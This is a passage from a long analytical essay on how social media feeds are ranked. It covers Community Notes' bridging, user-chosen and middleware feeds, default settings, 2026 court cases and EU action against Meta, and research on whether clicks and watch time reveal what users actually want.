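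But the result depends on what the platform counts as approval. Community Notes uses people's ratings of whether a note was helpful. A bridging score based on clicks would do nothing about the teaser for the Mill Bridge story, because people of every party would click to find out what the engineers found. Bridging wouldn't protect the schoolteacher either, if left and right both find the videos funny. It addresses content that pleases one camp at the other's expense, but people outside the transaction have other complaints too.

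### Somebody has to choose

Mark Fowler would have objected that all this puts an official's taste in place of the audience's. The usual answer is that somebody chose the engagement weights too, and no user voted on them. Platforms also already apply openly editorial standards. LinkedIn tries to predict whether a post shares knowledge and advice, and in 2021 Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

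I find this answer convincing against anyone who claims that engagement ranking is neutral, but it doesn't show that all standards are equally safe. A weight on replies is the same for every party, although its effects may not be. An editor who demotes "low-quality politics" can use that standard to demote the other side. Readers of Ekstra Bladet know whose judgment they are getting and can buy another paper, which is much less true of people on a platform where everyone they know has an account.

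Bridging partly avoids this problem, because the designers only fix the procedure and let raters from both camps judge each item, but they still have to choose which disagreements count. X's model places every rater on a single line. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that didn't divide them on the second line either, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most on it.

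Adding the second line wouldn't by itself get more of these notes published, since their note terms were low in both versions of the model, and some may just be worse notes. X would also have to decide whether a note needs support across both divides, which is stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which is looser, and it can't settle that from the data.

In practice, the public's agreement about what should spread varies by topic. X publishes 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, but 7.4% of those about elections and 6.7% of those about immigration.

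### Agreement and truth

Two camps can agree on something false or agree to ignore something true. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system in different languages, points out that bridging does not address omissions.

Published notes seem reliable, at least on some subjects. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. This is good evidence that requiring agreement across camps filters out errors, probably because each camp is quick to spot the other's errors. But Andreou and Sirivianos found that only 9% of notes on COVID and vaccines were published, and we can't infer from the accuracy of those how many of the other 91% were also right.

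The missing items matter less in a feed in that a post that scores badly on bridging only moves down, while an unpublished note stays hidden from the public. But they also matter more, because a feed is where most new claims have to first find an audience.

### Unpopular but correct

Suppose an engineer posts that Mill Bridge isn't safe to reopen after two weeks. Left-wing and right-wing drivers are equally tired of the detour and rate her post as unhelpful. She is right, but her post's note term is low, and adjusting for viewpoint won't raise it. Under engagement ranking, her post might at least have reached the few people who were keen to share it.

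Bridging protects a minority from a larger camp. In the example with ten raters, two people were enough to stop a note that the other eight loved. But it doesn't help those two publish a note of their own. Small language communities may also have too few raters to show agreement of any kind. Greek notes get a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and Andreou and Sirivianos attribute most of the lower publication rate of Greek notes to this.

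People in a minority may also stop saying what they think. In September 2022, Community Notes began to tie contributors' right to write notes to how well their ratings matched the eventual outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained had moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated in both periods, the correlation between sharing a note's viewpoint and rating it helpful fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

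Some of that could be good, since people who judge notes less by their politics are using the system as intended. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022, the month the "after" period starts, may also have changed how people rated. But controversial topics also got relatively fewer notes afterwards, which is hard to see as an improvement.

X could drop the rule that Alimohammadi and colleagues criticise without changing the bridging formula. They propose giving more influence to raters whose judgments are consistent after accounting for their viewpoint, even if those raters keep disagreeing with the outcome. Their method predicted unseen ratings better than X's, but it would also let raters who are consistently wrong keep their influence.

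A platform could also limit the damage by applying bridging only to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The engineer's followers would then see her warning as before. But the drivers who need it most generally don't follow engineers, so she would still have trouble reaching them.

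## The case for letting each user choose the ranking

Under engagement weights, editorial targets and bridging formulas, somebody other than the reader chooses the ranking. A fourth view is that users should each choose their own, rather than have the company or its critics choose for everyone, because people want different things from the same app. A nurse coming off a night shift may want silly videos, while a local councillor may want every post about Mill Bridge in the order it appeared. They could both have what they want without agreeing on a single ranking.

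Letting users choose the ranking would also avoid some of the difficulty of working out their considered preferences. A viewer who regrets watching celebrity gossip every night could pick a feed with less of it, and the platform wouldn't need a theory of what she really wants. But choice does little for people harmed by what others watch. A man who likes videos mocking a schoolteacher would pick a feed full of them, so protecting her requires some other rule.

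### What users can choose

The oldest option is a chronological feed, usually a tab called "Following" beside the main one. It is easy to explain, and anyone can check it by looking at the times on the posts. A tab with that name isn't always chronological, though. X, for example, may have started ranking its Following feed in 2025. A chronological tab also doesn't help someone who wants fewer teasers and more long articles, in whatever order.

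Bluesky, a social network that resembles early Twitter, lets outside developers build feeds. A developer runs a server that reads the network's public stream of posts and selects some by any rule the developer chooses, such as photographs of moss or posts from people who rarely post. When a user opens that feed, Bluesky's app requests posts from the server, which returns only an ordered list of identifiers. The app then fetches and displays the posts. The user keeps the same account and followers whichever feed she reads, so someone who stays on a network only for her friends could stop using a feed without losing them.

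In 2020 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed something similar, which they called middleware, for the largest platforms. Software from an independent company would sit between a platform and its users and rank or label posts by a standard each user had picked. A newspaper, a church and a consumer group could each offer such software. Facebook would still host the posts but would no longer set their order for people who had signed up with another provider.

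Ad blockers are probably the closest thing to middleware that has reached a mass audience, and Gamba and colleagues trace their history. By one estimate, Adblock Plus alone had about 100 million users by the late 2010s. Blockers relied on shared lists of rules that volunteers maintained in public, and anyone who disagreed with a decision could copy the list and change it. In 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus began letting "acceptable" advertisements through by default, and charged larger advertisers for inclusion. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of the part of Chrome that blockers depend on. Extensions had been able to inspect and cancel each request as it happened, but under the new design they must give the browser a limited set of rules in advance. Google cited security and speed, and developers disagree about how much the change weakened blockers. Firefox kept the old design, so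 people who want a blocker's full version can still get it by switching browsers.

An independent middleware ranker needs an income, and a publisher might pay it for a better position. The ranker can also work only with the posts the platform sends it. If Facebook's engagement model had already cut a few thousand candidates to fifty, the ranker could do little more than reorder those fifty. Sending it every candidate would create a privacy problem, because a user who signed up would be handing over her friends' posts along with her own history.

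The newest controls accept requests in ordinary language. In February 2026 Threads, Meta's rival to X, introduced "Dear Algo". A user writes a public post that begins with those words and asks for more or less of a subject, and the feed adjusts for three days. Users can ask this kind of control for things that no menu would list, such as "local news, but no headlines that hide what happened". The platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues thought that generative AI might make such controls practical, but saw two obstacles. Few users press even a simple button, so fewer still may write a sentence. The AI also needs enough information about each post to follow the request, and for the one about headlines it would have to read the article behind every link. Because a Dear Algo request lapses after three days, it also suits a passing mood better than a lasting decision about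 how to spend one's time.

### Most people leave the controls alone

On most of the platforms at that workshop, only a few percent of users used any ranking control apart from following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the algorithmic feed. One platform found that prompts and more visible buttons could raise the use of controls as much as tenfold. If only 1% of users had used the controls before, a tenfold increase would still leave 90% with the platform's default ranking.

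The best evidence that defaults matter comes from a 2021 internal Meta document about hiding the number of likes on posts. Cunningham and colleagues take the figures from a Massachusetts court case. When people had to turn the feature on, 0.72% hid like counts, compared with 35% who left them hidden when the feature was on by default.

In these figures, 65% of the users whose like counts were hidden turned them back on, though people usually cite the figures to show that users accept whatever they get. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 65 of every 100 people wanted to see like counts enough to turn them back on, one wanted them gone enough to find the setting, and the other 34 or so would have kept either arrangement. Some of those 34 may have had no opinion, and others may have had one but never found the control. We can't tell from the figures how many were in each group. According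 to other Meta documents in the same case, young users rarely changed their settings and said in surveys that trying to change their notification settings was "overwhelming".

A control that hardly anybody uses can still improve the feed for everyone else. Facebook found in 2022 that people gave negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when it trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, and used the predictions in ranking, the "worth your time" measure rose by 3.3% and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. This slightly complicates the case for choice, because the few people who click the X also help rank posts for everyone else. Some users deliberately report or block posts to bury them for others, so platforms cap how much those signals count.

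### What the default should be

A platform that offers a dozen feeds still chooses for most of its users through its default, so it needs a rule for setting that default. It could use the feed that the majority wants, or the one that does the least damage to people it doesn't suit. Alternatively, it could have no default and make everybody choose at sign-up.

These rules can give different answers. In a hypothetical group of 100 new users, 60 are better off with an engagement-ranked feed and 40 with a calmer one that demotes clickbait. With the wrong feed, each of the 60 loses 1 unit, mostly through boredom, and each of the 40 loses 3, mostly in evenings they regret. Bored people look for something livelier, so half of the 60 would switch away from the calmer feed, but only two of the 40 would get round to leaving the engagement feed. If everyone has to choose at sign-up, a quarter of each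 group choose the wrong feed and stay with it.

| Rule | Default | Wrong feed at first | Later switch | Wrong feed in the end | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's choice | Engagement | 40 | 2 | 38 | 114 |
| Least harmful error | Calmer | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Forced choice | None | 25 | 0 | 25 | 45 |

The majority rule is attractive because nobody has to judge whose loss is worse. It counts every user equally, which is fair enough when the wrong feed is about equally bad for everybody. But the platform has to know what the majority wants, and the number of people who keep a default is poor evidence of that. Someone who stays on Twitter's ranked feed may love it or may never have noticed the other tab. Leaving a default is better evidence because it takes some effort, so a platform could give different defaults to random groups and compare how many people leave each one. By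 that test, the majority's view of like counts is clear, because 65% is a majority whatever the other 35% think.

In the example, choosing the default whose errors do the least harm favours the calmer feed, and this result doesn't depend on the loss of 3. With the same switching rates, the calmer default would still do better if everyone lost only 1, with a total loss of 30 rather than 38, because more of the people it doesn't suit switch away from it. How often this happens on real feeds is uncertain. Meta's figures fit the pattern, but they would look the same if most people simply like seeing like counts.

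This rule also needs somebody to decide what counts as harm, although user choice was meant to remove the need for such a judge. The judge may also be wrong. An internal Instagram study found that hiding likes, which seems kind to anxious users, reduced reports of negative social comparison by only 2% and had no effect on general well-being. On that evidence, there is little reason to hide the counts from adults by default and make 65% of them undo it.

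A forced choice leaves the fewest people in the wrong feed. In the example, it would also produce the smallest loss if fewer than one person in six chose wrongly. An error rate that low may be hard to achieve at sign-up, when people have never seen either feed and want to get past the screen. Whoever writes the screen can also steer them by calling one feed "Best for you" and the other "Basic". It would be fairer to let people try each feed for a week, then ask them to choose, and keep that choice until they change it. Even then, some will tap the nearest button, so the order of the buttons acts as a small default.

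### Laws that add an option

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to assess things like a person's interests or behaviour. Platforms don't have to make that version the default. The first large platforms have had to comply since August 2023.

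A chronological feed meets this requirement. So would a list of the most popular videos in the country, because showing everyone the same list requires no profile. Reddit's old "hot" formula would also qualify, although it favours posts that get votes quickly. The Act therefore lets users opt out of personalisation, but the feed they get instead may still promote clickbait.

A choice of feed is also less useful if it doesn't last. Facebook and Instagram had been returning users to the personalised feed after they chose one without profiling. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve that choice for Dutch users. Meta said it would appeal. In 2026 Australia proposed its own opt-out. An opt-out leaves users in the original feed until they act, so if Twitter's experience is any guide, it would change the ranking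 for at most a tenth of them.

### Courts and regulators turn to design

Other cases rest on the claim that a setting doesn't help people if the product discourages them from using it. Infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might have stopped to decide whether to go on. Autoplay starts another video every few minutes unless the viewer stops it.

The Los Angeles jury in Kaley's case accepted a version of this in March 2026. It found that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and had failed to warn users of the risks, Scientific American reports. The jury awarded $6 million. On 9 June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026),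 and YouTube followed later that month.

European regulators have challenged the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), published on 10 July, objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and "highly personalised" recommendations. It says these features shift the brain into "autopilot mode". The Commission found that users could easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools and that the tools didn't meaningfully reduce use. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, and make the recommender system "less engagement-oriented".

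Unlike an Article 38 option, that last demand would affect people who never open the settings, but it is also the vaguest. A regulator can see whether autoplay is off, but it isn't obvious when a value function with sixty predictions stops being engagement-oriented. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a commentary on a site for constitutional lawyers, calls the legal basis contestable and the announcement largely strategic and symbolic. The findings are preliminary, and Meta has the right to reply before any decision. A final decision against Meta could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion based on its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The Commission had made a similar preliminary finding against TikTok in February, as the law firm Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* notes.

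A New Mexico court ruled on 6 August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, after a jury trial on consumer-protection claims in February and March and a second trial before a judge in May. It found that the platforms had contributed to a mental health crisis among the young and facilitated child sexual exploitation, according to Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. The judge treated the harm as pollution and compared the platforms to factories. He ordered a $567 million fund, warnings, and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) adds that the order set no deadline for the new measures, applies only in New Mexico, and faces an appeal from Meta.

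The largest case ended without a verdict on 26 August, eight days into a federal trial in California, when Meta settled with 51 attorneys general from states and territories for up to $17 billion over ten years. The same day, the judge approved the agreement with the 29 states whose case she was hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement. Florida's attorney general called the sum "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*.

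### Why minors get less choice

The settlement's new limits apply to users under 18 and mostly replace their choices with rules. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also stop showing teenagers like counts, which 0.72% of people had turned off for themselves.

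The case for choice assumes that users are usually the best judges of their own interests, but few people believe that of a ten-year-old. The law already lets parents and the state overrule children about school, alcohol and gambling. Young people have also had less time to find out which habits they will regret. Adding more settings is also weak protection for teenagers if they find settings overwhelming.

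Ranking is the exception, because teenagers get the option of a non-personalised feed but the personalised one remains the default. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026) says that Meta must show them prompts with clear options to turn off autoplay and the personalised feed. Most teenagers probably won't switch, but a noticeable minority may if prompts work as well here as they did on the platform that raised participation tenfold.

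Parents can change this by requiring the chronological feed or turning off autoplay for their children, according to EPIC, an American privacy group. This gives the decision to somebody with better judgment than a child, though parents also have to change default settings. The Commission concluded in its July findings that Meta's existing parental controls work only for parents who have enough technical skill and time and make enough effort. A parent's choice can also conflict with an older teenager's reasonable wishes. A 16-year-old whose parents had switched off personalised recommendations would be less likely to make a discovery like Ellie House's, though she could still follow any account she already knew about.

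Age is a crude boundary. A user gets two hours a day the day before her eighteenth birthday and no limit the next day, although her habits are the same. Limits on one company's apps can also send teenagers to another's, and Meta says this is why it wants TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* points out that this would also spare Meta a competitive disadvantage. Both motives fit the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among students. The settlement tries to move everyone together. The daily limit falls to one hour if the other platforms agree to similar terms, and according to EPIC about 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube matching both the restrictions and the payments.

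### Whether a feed is speech

Techdirt, an American blog on technology policy, objects that verdicts like the one in Los Angeles in effect punish speech. It argues that infinite scroll and autoplay do nothing by themselves. Nobody would object to an endless scroll of bus timetables, so a jury that blames the scroll is really blaming the posts. This matters in the United States because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from much of the liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects the posts themselves. The cost would also be harder for small platforms to bear. Meta takes in $6 million in revenue about every 15 minutes, while a small forum might close rather than face one such trial.

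One reply is that a harm can need two causes. A casino's lack of clocks wouldn't keep anybody in an empty room, but it may keep gamblers at the tables longer. Massachusetts's highest court reasoned similarly in April 2026 when it held that Section 230 doesn't automatically shield companies from claims about how they design their own products. The reply is persuasive for notifications at two in the morning, because a rule can ban them regardless of what they contain. It is much weaker for ranking, because a ranking puts some posts above others, so an order to change it is an order about which posts people see.

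In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court majority treated a platform's decisions about which posts to favour under its own standards as expression protected by the First Amendment. It left open whether that protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave. The more a company insists that its feed merely gives people what they want, the harder it is to argue that the feed is the company's own speech. A company that penalises clickbait and gives weight to civic knowledge in its ranking has a stronger claim to protection, so a law that dictated an editorial mix, like the one IPPR proposes for Britain, would probably fare badly in an American court.

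A California law bars platforms from giving minors a personalised feed unless a parent consents. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand against a challenge from NetChoice, an industry group, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how that feed works. But it blocked the part that hid like counts from minors by default. Meta (2025) sued California's attorney general two months later. Nine months after that, the company agreed to remove like counts for teenagers, which it can do by contract even if the state has no power to require it.

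The objection is weakest against laws that only add a choice. A platform that must offer a feed without profiling can still offer its own feed, rank it however it likes and show it first. Such a law therefore changes little for people who keep the default.

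## Do clicks, votes and watch time reveal what users want?

Platforms need evidence of what users want to set a default feed, and most of the evidence they have is a record of what users did. Economists treat such choices as revealed preferences, while critics reply that people often choose things they regret. Both are right some of the time, so it would help to know when what users do differs from what they want, and by how much.

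### The host who refills the bowl

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips, concludes that she loves them, and refills it. She goes home wishing she had eaten fewer. The host meant well but misread her behaviour. If the bowl had held salad, he would probably have been right to refill it.

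Their model puts the guest in front of a feed and gives her two selves. An impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. A forward-looking self asks whether staying is worth the time. Four quantities describe the visit:

- v is the average value of an item to her forward-looking self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she is still interested in seeing more.
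- p is the chance that an item appeals to her impulsive self, which carries her on to the next one before she has decided anything.

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

While her interest lasts, she sees one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each of these items gives her v and costs her W. Then her interest ends, but she can't leave until an item fails to hook her. She watches at least one more with probability p and at least two more with probability p², which adds p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) items. She gets nothing from these, and each still costs her W. So

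expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Her forward-looking self decides whether to open the app, and does not open it if the expected utility is negative. Here are some possible visits with W = 1 and v = 2.

| p | q | Items she wanted | Items on impulse | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
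| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0.8 | No visit | No visit | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A platform that doubles a user's session from 5 items to 10 may have doubled her utility or reduced it to zero, and it can't tell which from session length. If it keeps raising p, her sessions keep getting longer until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a heavy user who one day announces that he is deleting his account.

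They prove that if a platform can change only p, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. Users also got zero utility in the clickbait game of Immorlica and colleagues, but there creators were competing for a place in the ranking. Here the platform wants its users to be happy and goes wrong because it treats time spent as a measure of happiness.

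Moreishness isn't always bad, since a funny video can keep people watching and also please them. Suppose v rises with p, with v = 2 + p. Her utility is then highest when p is about 0.55, where she sees about six items and her utility is 6.5, compared with 5 when p is zero. Up to that point, longer sessions are better for her. A platform that wants the longest possible sessions raises p to about 0.90, where she sees 14.5 items and her utility is zero.

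Engagement can also mislead when impulse plays no part. Suppose she wants to fix a tap. One set of short videos has a v of 5 and a q of 0.5, so she watches two on average and gets 8. A padded series has a v of 1.5 and a q of 0.9, so she watches ten on average and gets 5. The padded series gets more watch time, even though she benefits less from it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish or holds her interest for longer with less value per item.

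Engagement is a good guide to what users want when none of the content on offer is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. In a conference poster on the model, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan give the example of calculus tutorials, where the most-viewed one might be the best.

An extension covers pages that offer a choice of thumbnails. A longer list is more likely to include something the user really wants, but it also contains more bait. If each thumbnail has an independent 10% chance of triggering an impulsive click, a page of ten has a 65% chance of triggering at least one.

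### What the model takes for granted

The model proves that session length can't distinguish the two cases, but it doesn't measure p on TikTok or X. It also counts only the forward-looking self's utility, which assumes that this is the person's true self. Someone who thinks the impulsive self has an equal claim would give the impulsive items some value, so the visit with p = 5/6 would be worth more than zero.

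The model gives some support to the argument from return visits. A user who correctly predicts how her visits will go, and keeps coming back, must be getting a net benefit of at least zero. But a user whose net benefit is almost nothing returns as reliably as one whose net benefit is 10, so retention is a weak measure of how much good the feed does her.

Her predictions may also be wrong. Suppose the true p is 0.9 but she believes it is 0.8. She opens the app expecting to gain 1, watches 14 items on average, and ends up 4 worse off than if she had stayed away. She could do this every evening until she corrected her estimate. The model also leaves out habit, since it treats what she watches tonight as having no effect on what she wants tomorrow.

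### How much of their use people regret

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) look back on the screen-time experiment in which people set their own limits, which also measured habit. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and paid some of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these people were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Using an app less now apparently makes it easier to use it less later, and the reverse should hold too.

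Allcott and colleagues combined this result with the effect of the limits in an economic model. They estimate that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. Participants also consistently underestimated their future use of the apps, so the user who mistakes 0.9 for 0.8 is plausible.

People differ widely around this average. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut back by more than a fifth. An hour of scrolling is therefore fairly good evidence of what some people want but poor evidence for others, so a platform couldn't correct for self-control problems by taking 31% off everyone's watch time.

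Allcott and colleagues also estimate that overuse cost people only $4.62 each over three weeks. At 48 minutes of unwanted use a day, that is about 27 cents an hour. The total for all American users is about $20 billion a year. By comparison, they cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and over $300 billion of value a year. A defender of engagement ranking could accept these figures and argue that people want about two-thirds of their use and lose little from the rest. But the estimate of the loss depends on simplifying assumptions and leaves out how one person's use draws in their friends.

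The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread to every large app. The researchers also walked people through setting their limits, so a button in a settings menu would have had a smaller effect. However, the estimated share of unwanted use rose when the researchers adjusted the sample to resemble the American population.

For ranking, the experiment's main limitation is that it measured minutes in apps, including web browsers, rather than reactions to particular posts. A platform needs to know which posts people regret before it can demote them. Allcott and colleagues suggest distinguishing addictive features, which people use in the moment but would reject if choosing in advance, from merely engaging ones, which they would also choose in advance. Both increase time spent, but a platform could tell them apart by, for example, turning on autoplay for a random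 half of its users and checking whether they then set themselves tighter limits.

### Asking about one tweet at a time

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed while hiding them, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets shuffled together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

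The table gives the ranked feed's difference from the chronological one in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary.

| What participants reported | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger in the tweet, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in the tweet, political tweets | +0.75 |
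| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| How they felt about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |

If answers followed a bell curve, participants would rate a random tweet from the ranked feed higher than a random one from the chronological feed about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, they would do so only 45 times in 100. Participants also felt angrier and slightly happier after reading the ranked tweets. The researchers had predicted that happiness would rise but had expected anger to fall, because they assumed Twitter tested whether its ranking kept people coming back.

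Twitter's own experiment had found that people with a chronological feed saw 38% fewer posts, which means that people with the engagement-ranked feed saw 61% more. That extra use isn't necessarily compulsive, even though people hardly prefer the posts that the ranked feed shows them. In the two-selves model with no impulse at all, raising q from 0.8 to 0.876 makes a session 61% longer, so slightly better posts could account for the difference. The political tweets are harder to explain this way, because there the system that selected for engagement chose posts that people wanted less.

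Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the answers. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry and less hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed. So people who say they want less hostility may mainly want less of it aimed at them, and a feed built from their answers could be more pleasant and more one-sided.

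The researchers avoided this with a small change. When tweets had the same score, they chose the less hostile ones instead of picking at random. Hostility fell a great deal, and readers didn't see more from their own side. Ties are common because there are only three possible answers, so the platform can often apply another standard without overruling anybody.

The third feed was chosen from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. Participants might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if there had been more to choose from. They were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. X has since replaced the ranking system they judged.

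### Decisions against the clock

Recommender systems learn from people's behaviour, yet they can pick posts that those people say they don't want. One explanation is that people behave differently when they are in a hurry, and feeds record mostly hurried behaviour. Lerman made a similar argument without measuring the effect. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested the explanation experimentally, using favouritism towards one's own race and gender as the example of impulsive behaviour.

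Researchers asked 981 people to choose four films from 42, each recommended by a named stranger. The names suggested the strangers' race and gender, but the researchers had assigned them to the films at random. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Others had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty.

Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the stranger seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unhurried participants. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and used both to rank films for the same people. Time pressure alone changed what the algorithms learned about people's taste in films. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than other recommendations, while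 the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, supports this less well. Participants showed no clear favouritism, whether rushed or not, but the algorithms that learned from their choices still ranked own-group recommendations higher, by 3.3 places after rushed choices and 1.9 after unhurried ones. This can happen because averaging over many people cancels out most of the random variation in individual choices, so a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves can determine the order of the list. The experiment didn't confirm that rushing caused the bias.

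Agan and colleagues also studied two parts of Facebook: the News Feed and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. People reported that they scroll through posts more automatically than they choose friends. Among 662 American users, the News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even when the user had said they wanted to see both equally. The researchers found no such gap in People You May Know. The same pattern appeared between Hindus and Muslims in India.

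The comparison fits the theory, but the two systems differ in many ways besides haste. The researchers also asked users how much they wanted to see each post, but how familiar each suggested friend was. If users exaggerated their interest in posts by friends of other races, the News Feed would look biased even if it weren't. They would have less reason to exaggerate how familiar someone was. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 they asked had guessed.

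Slower judgment doesn't always make people less partial to their own side. In the Twitter audit, ranking tweets by people's answers showed them fewer from their political opponents. People may endorse favouring their own party after thinking about it, though most would not endorse favouring their own race.

If haste is part of the problem, a platform could give more weight to actions that take some thought. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that the most valuable actions for long-term retention tend to be those that take effort or show a clear intention, such as bookmarking a post, following its author or writing a longer comment. But Facebook gave points for long comments even when they were angry, and a user who deliberately writes an angry comment may want the author to stop.

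### When publishers choose what people can click on

Users' behaviour also depends on what they are offered. *The Distorting Effects of Producer Strategies* (Stewart, Arechar and colleagues, 2024) uses game theory to show how readers who prefer accurate news can end up clicking more on false stories than on true ones. If a site publishes dull true stories alongside thrilling false ones, readers who aren't paying much attention click on the thrilling ones. The site's traffic figures then suggest that readers prefer false stories, although it never offered them a thrilling true one.

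In the experiments that accompany the model, people strongly preferred to click on and share headlines they thought were accurate. This held even for a group of Twitter users who had shared links to misinformation sites. Stewart and colleagues also compared Facebook engagement with accuracy ratings for 1,000 headlines. Headlines that seemed more accurate got more engagement on mainstream sites but less on misinformation sites. Some of that difference may come from the sites having different readers, but a preference for false news alone can't explain both results.

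This weakens a common defence of sensational feeds, that people must want them because they keep clicking. It also means that even a perfect record of clicks would show only how people choose among the stories that publishers have decided to write.

### Ten coins and one minute

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) compared the news posts that Americans aged 19 to 24 engaged with to the ones they said they wanted. In late 2024 they gave each participant one minute with a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and told them to react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same types to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources than to posts from unreliable ones, but they hadn't engaged with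 reliable sources any more in the mock feed.

The study can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues wanted to learn how people explain it and left out anyone who didn't have one. Their final sample was 20 people. They counted a gap whenever someone engaged with a low-quality post in the mock feed, even with a single like, and then gave that type of post no more than one coin. The one-minute timer may also have produced some of the gap, since Agan and colleagues used a clock for that purpose.

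The interviews are more informative. One participant had liked a conspiracy theory post and then got many more. Participants also built a feed from fifteen posts for an imaginary person of about their age. Their feeds resembled an engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. They put reliable sources near the top and, on average, included about as wide a range of political views as the engagement ranking did.

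That range of views seems to contradict the Twitter audit, in which people's answers made the feed more one-sided. The most likely reason is that Milli and colleagues asked what people wanted to see themselves, while Kim and colleagues asked what somebody else should see. People may well think that others should hear both sides and still prefer to skip the side they disagree with.

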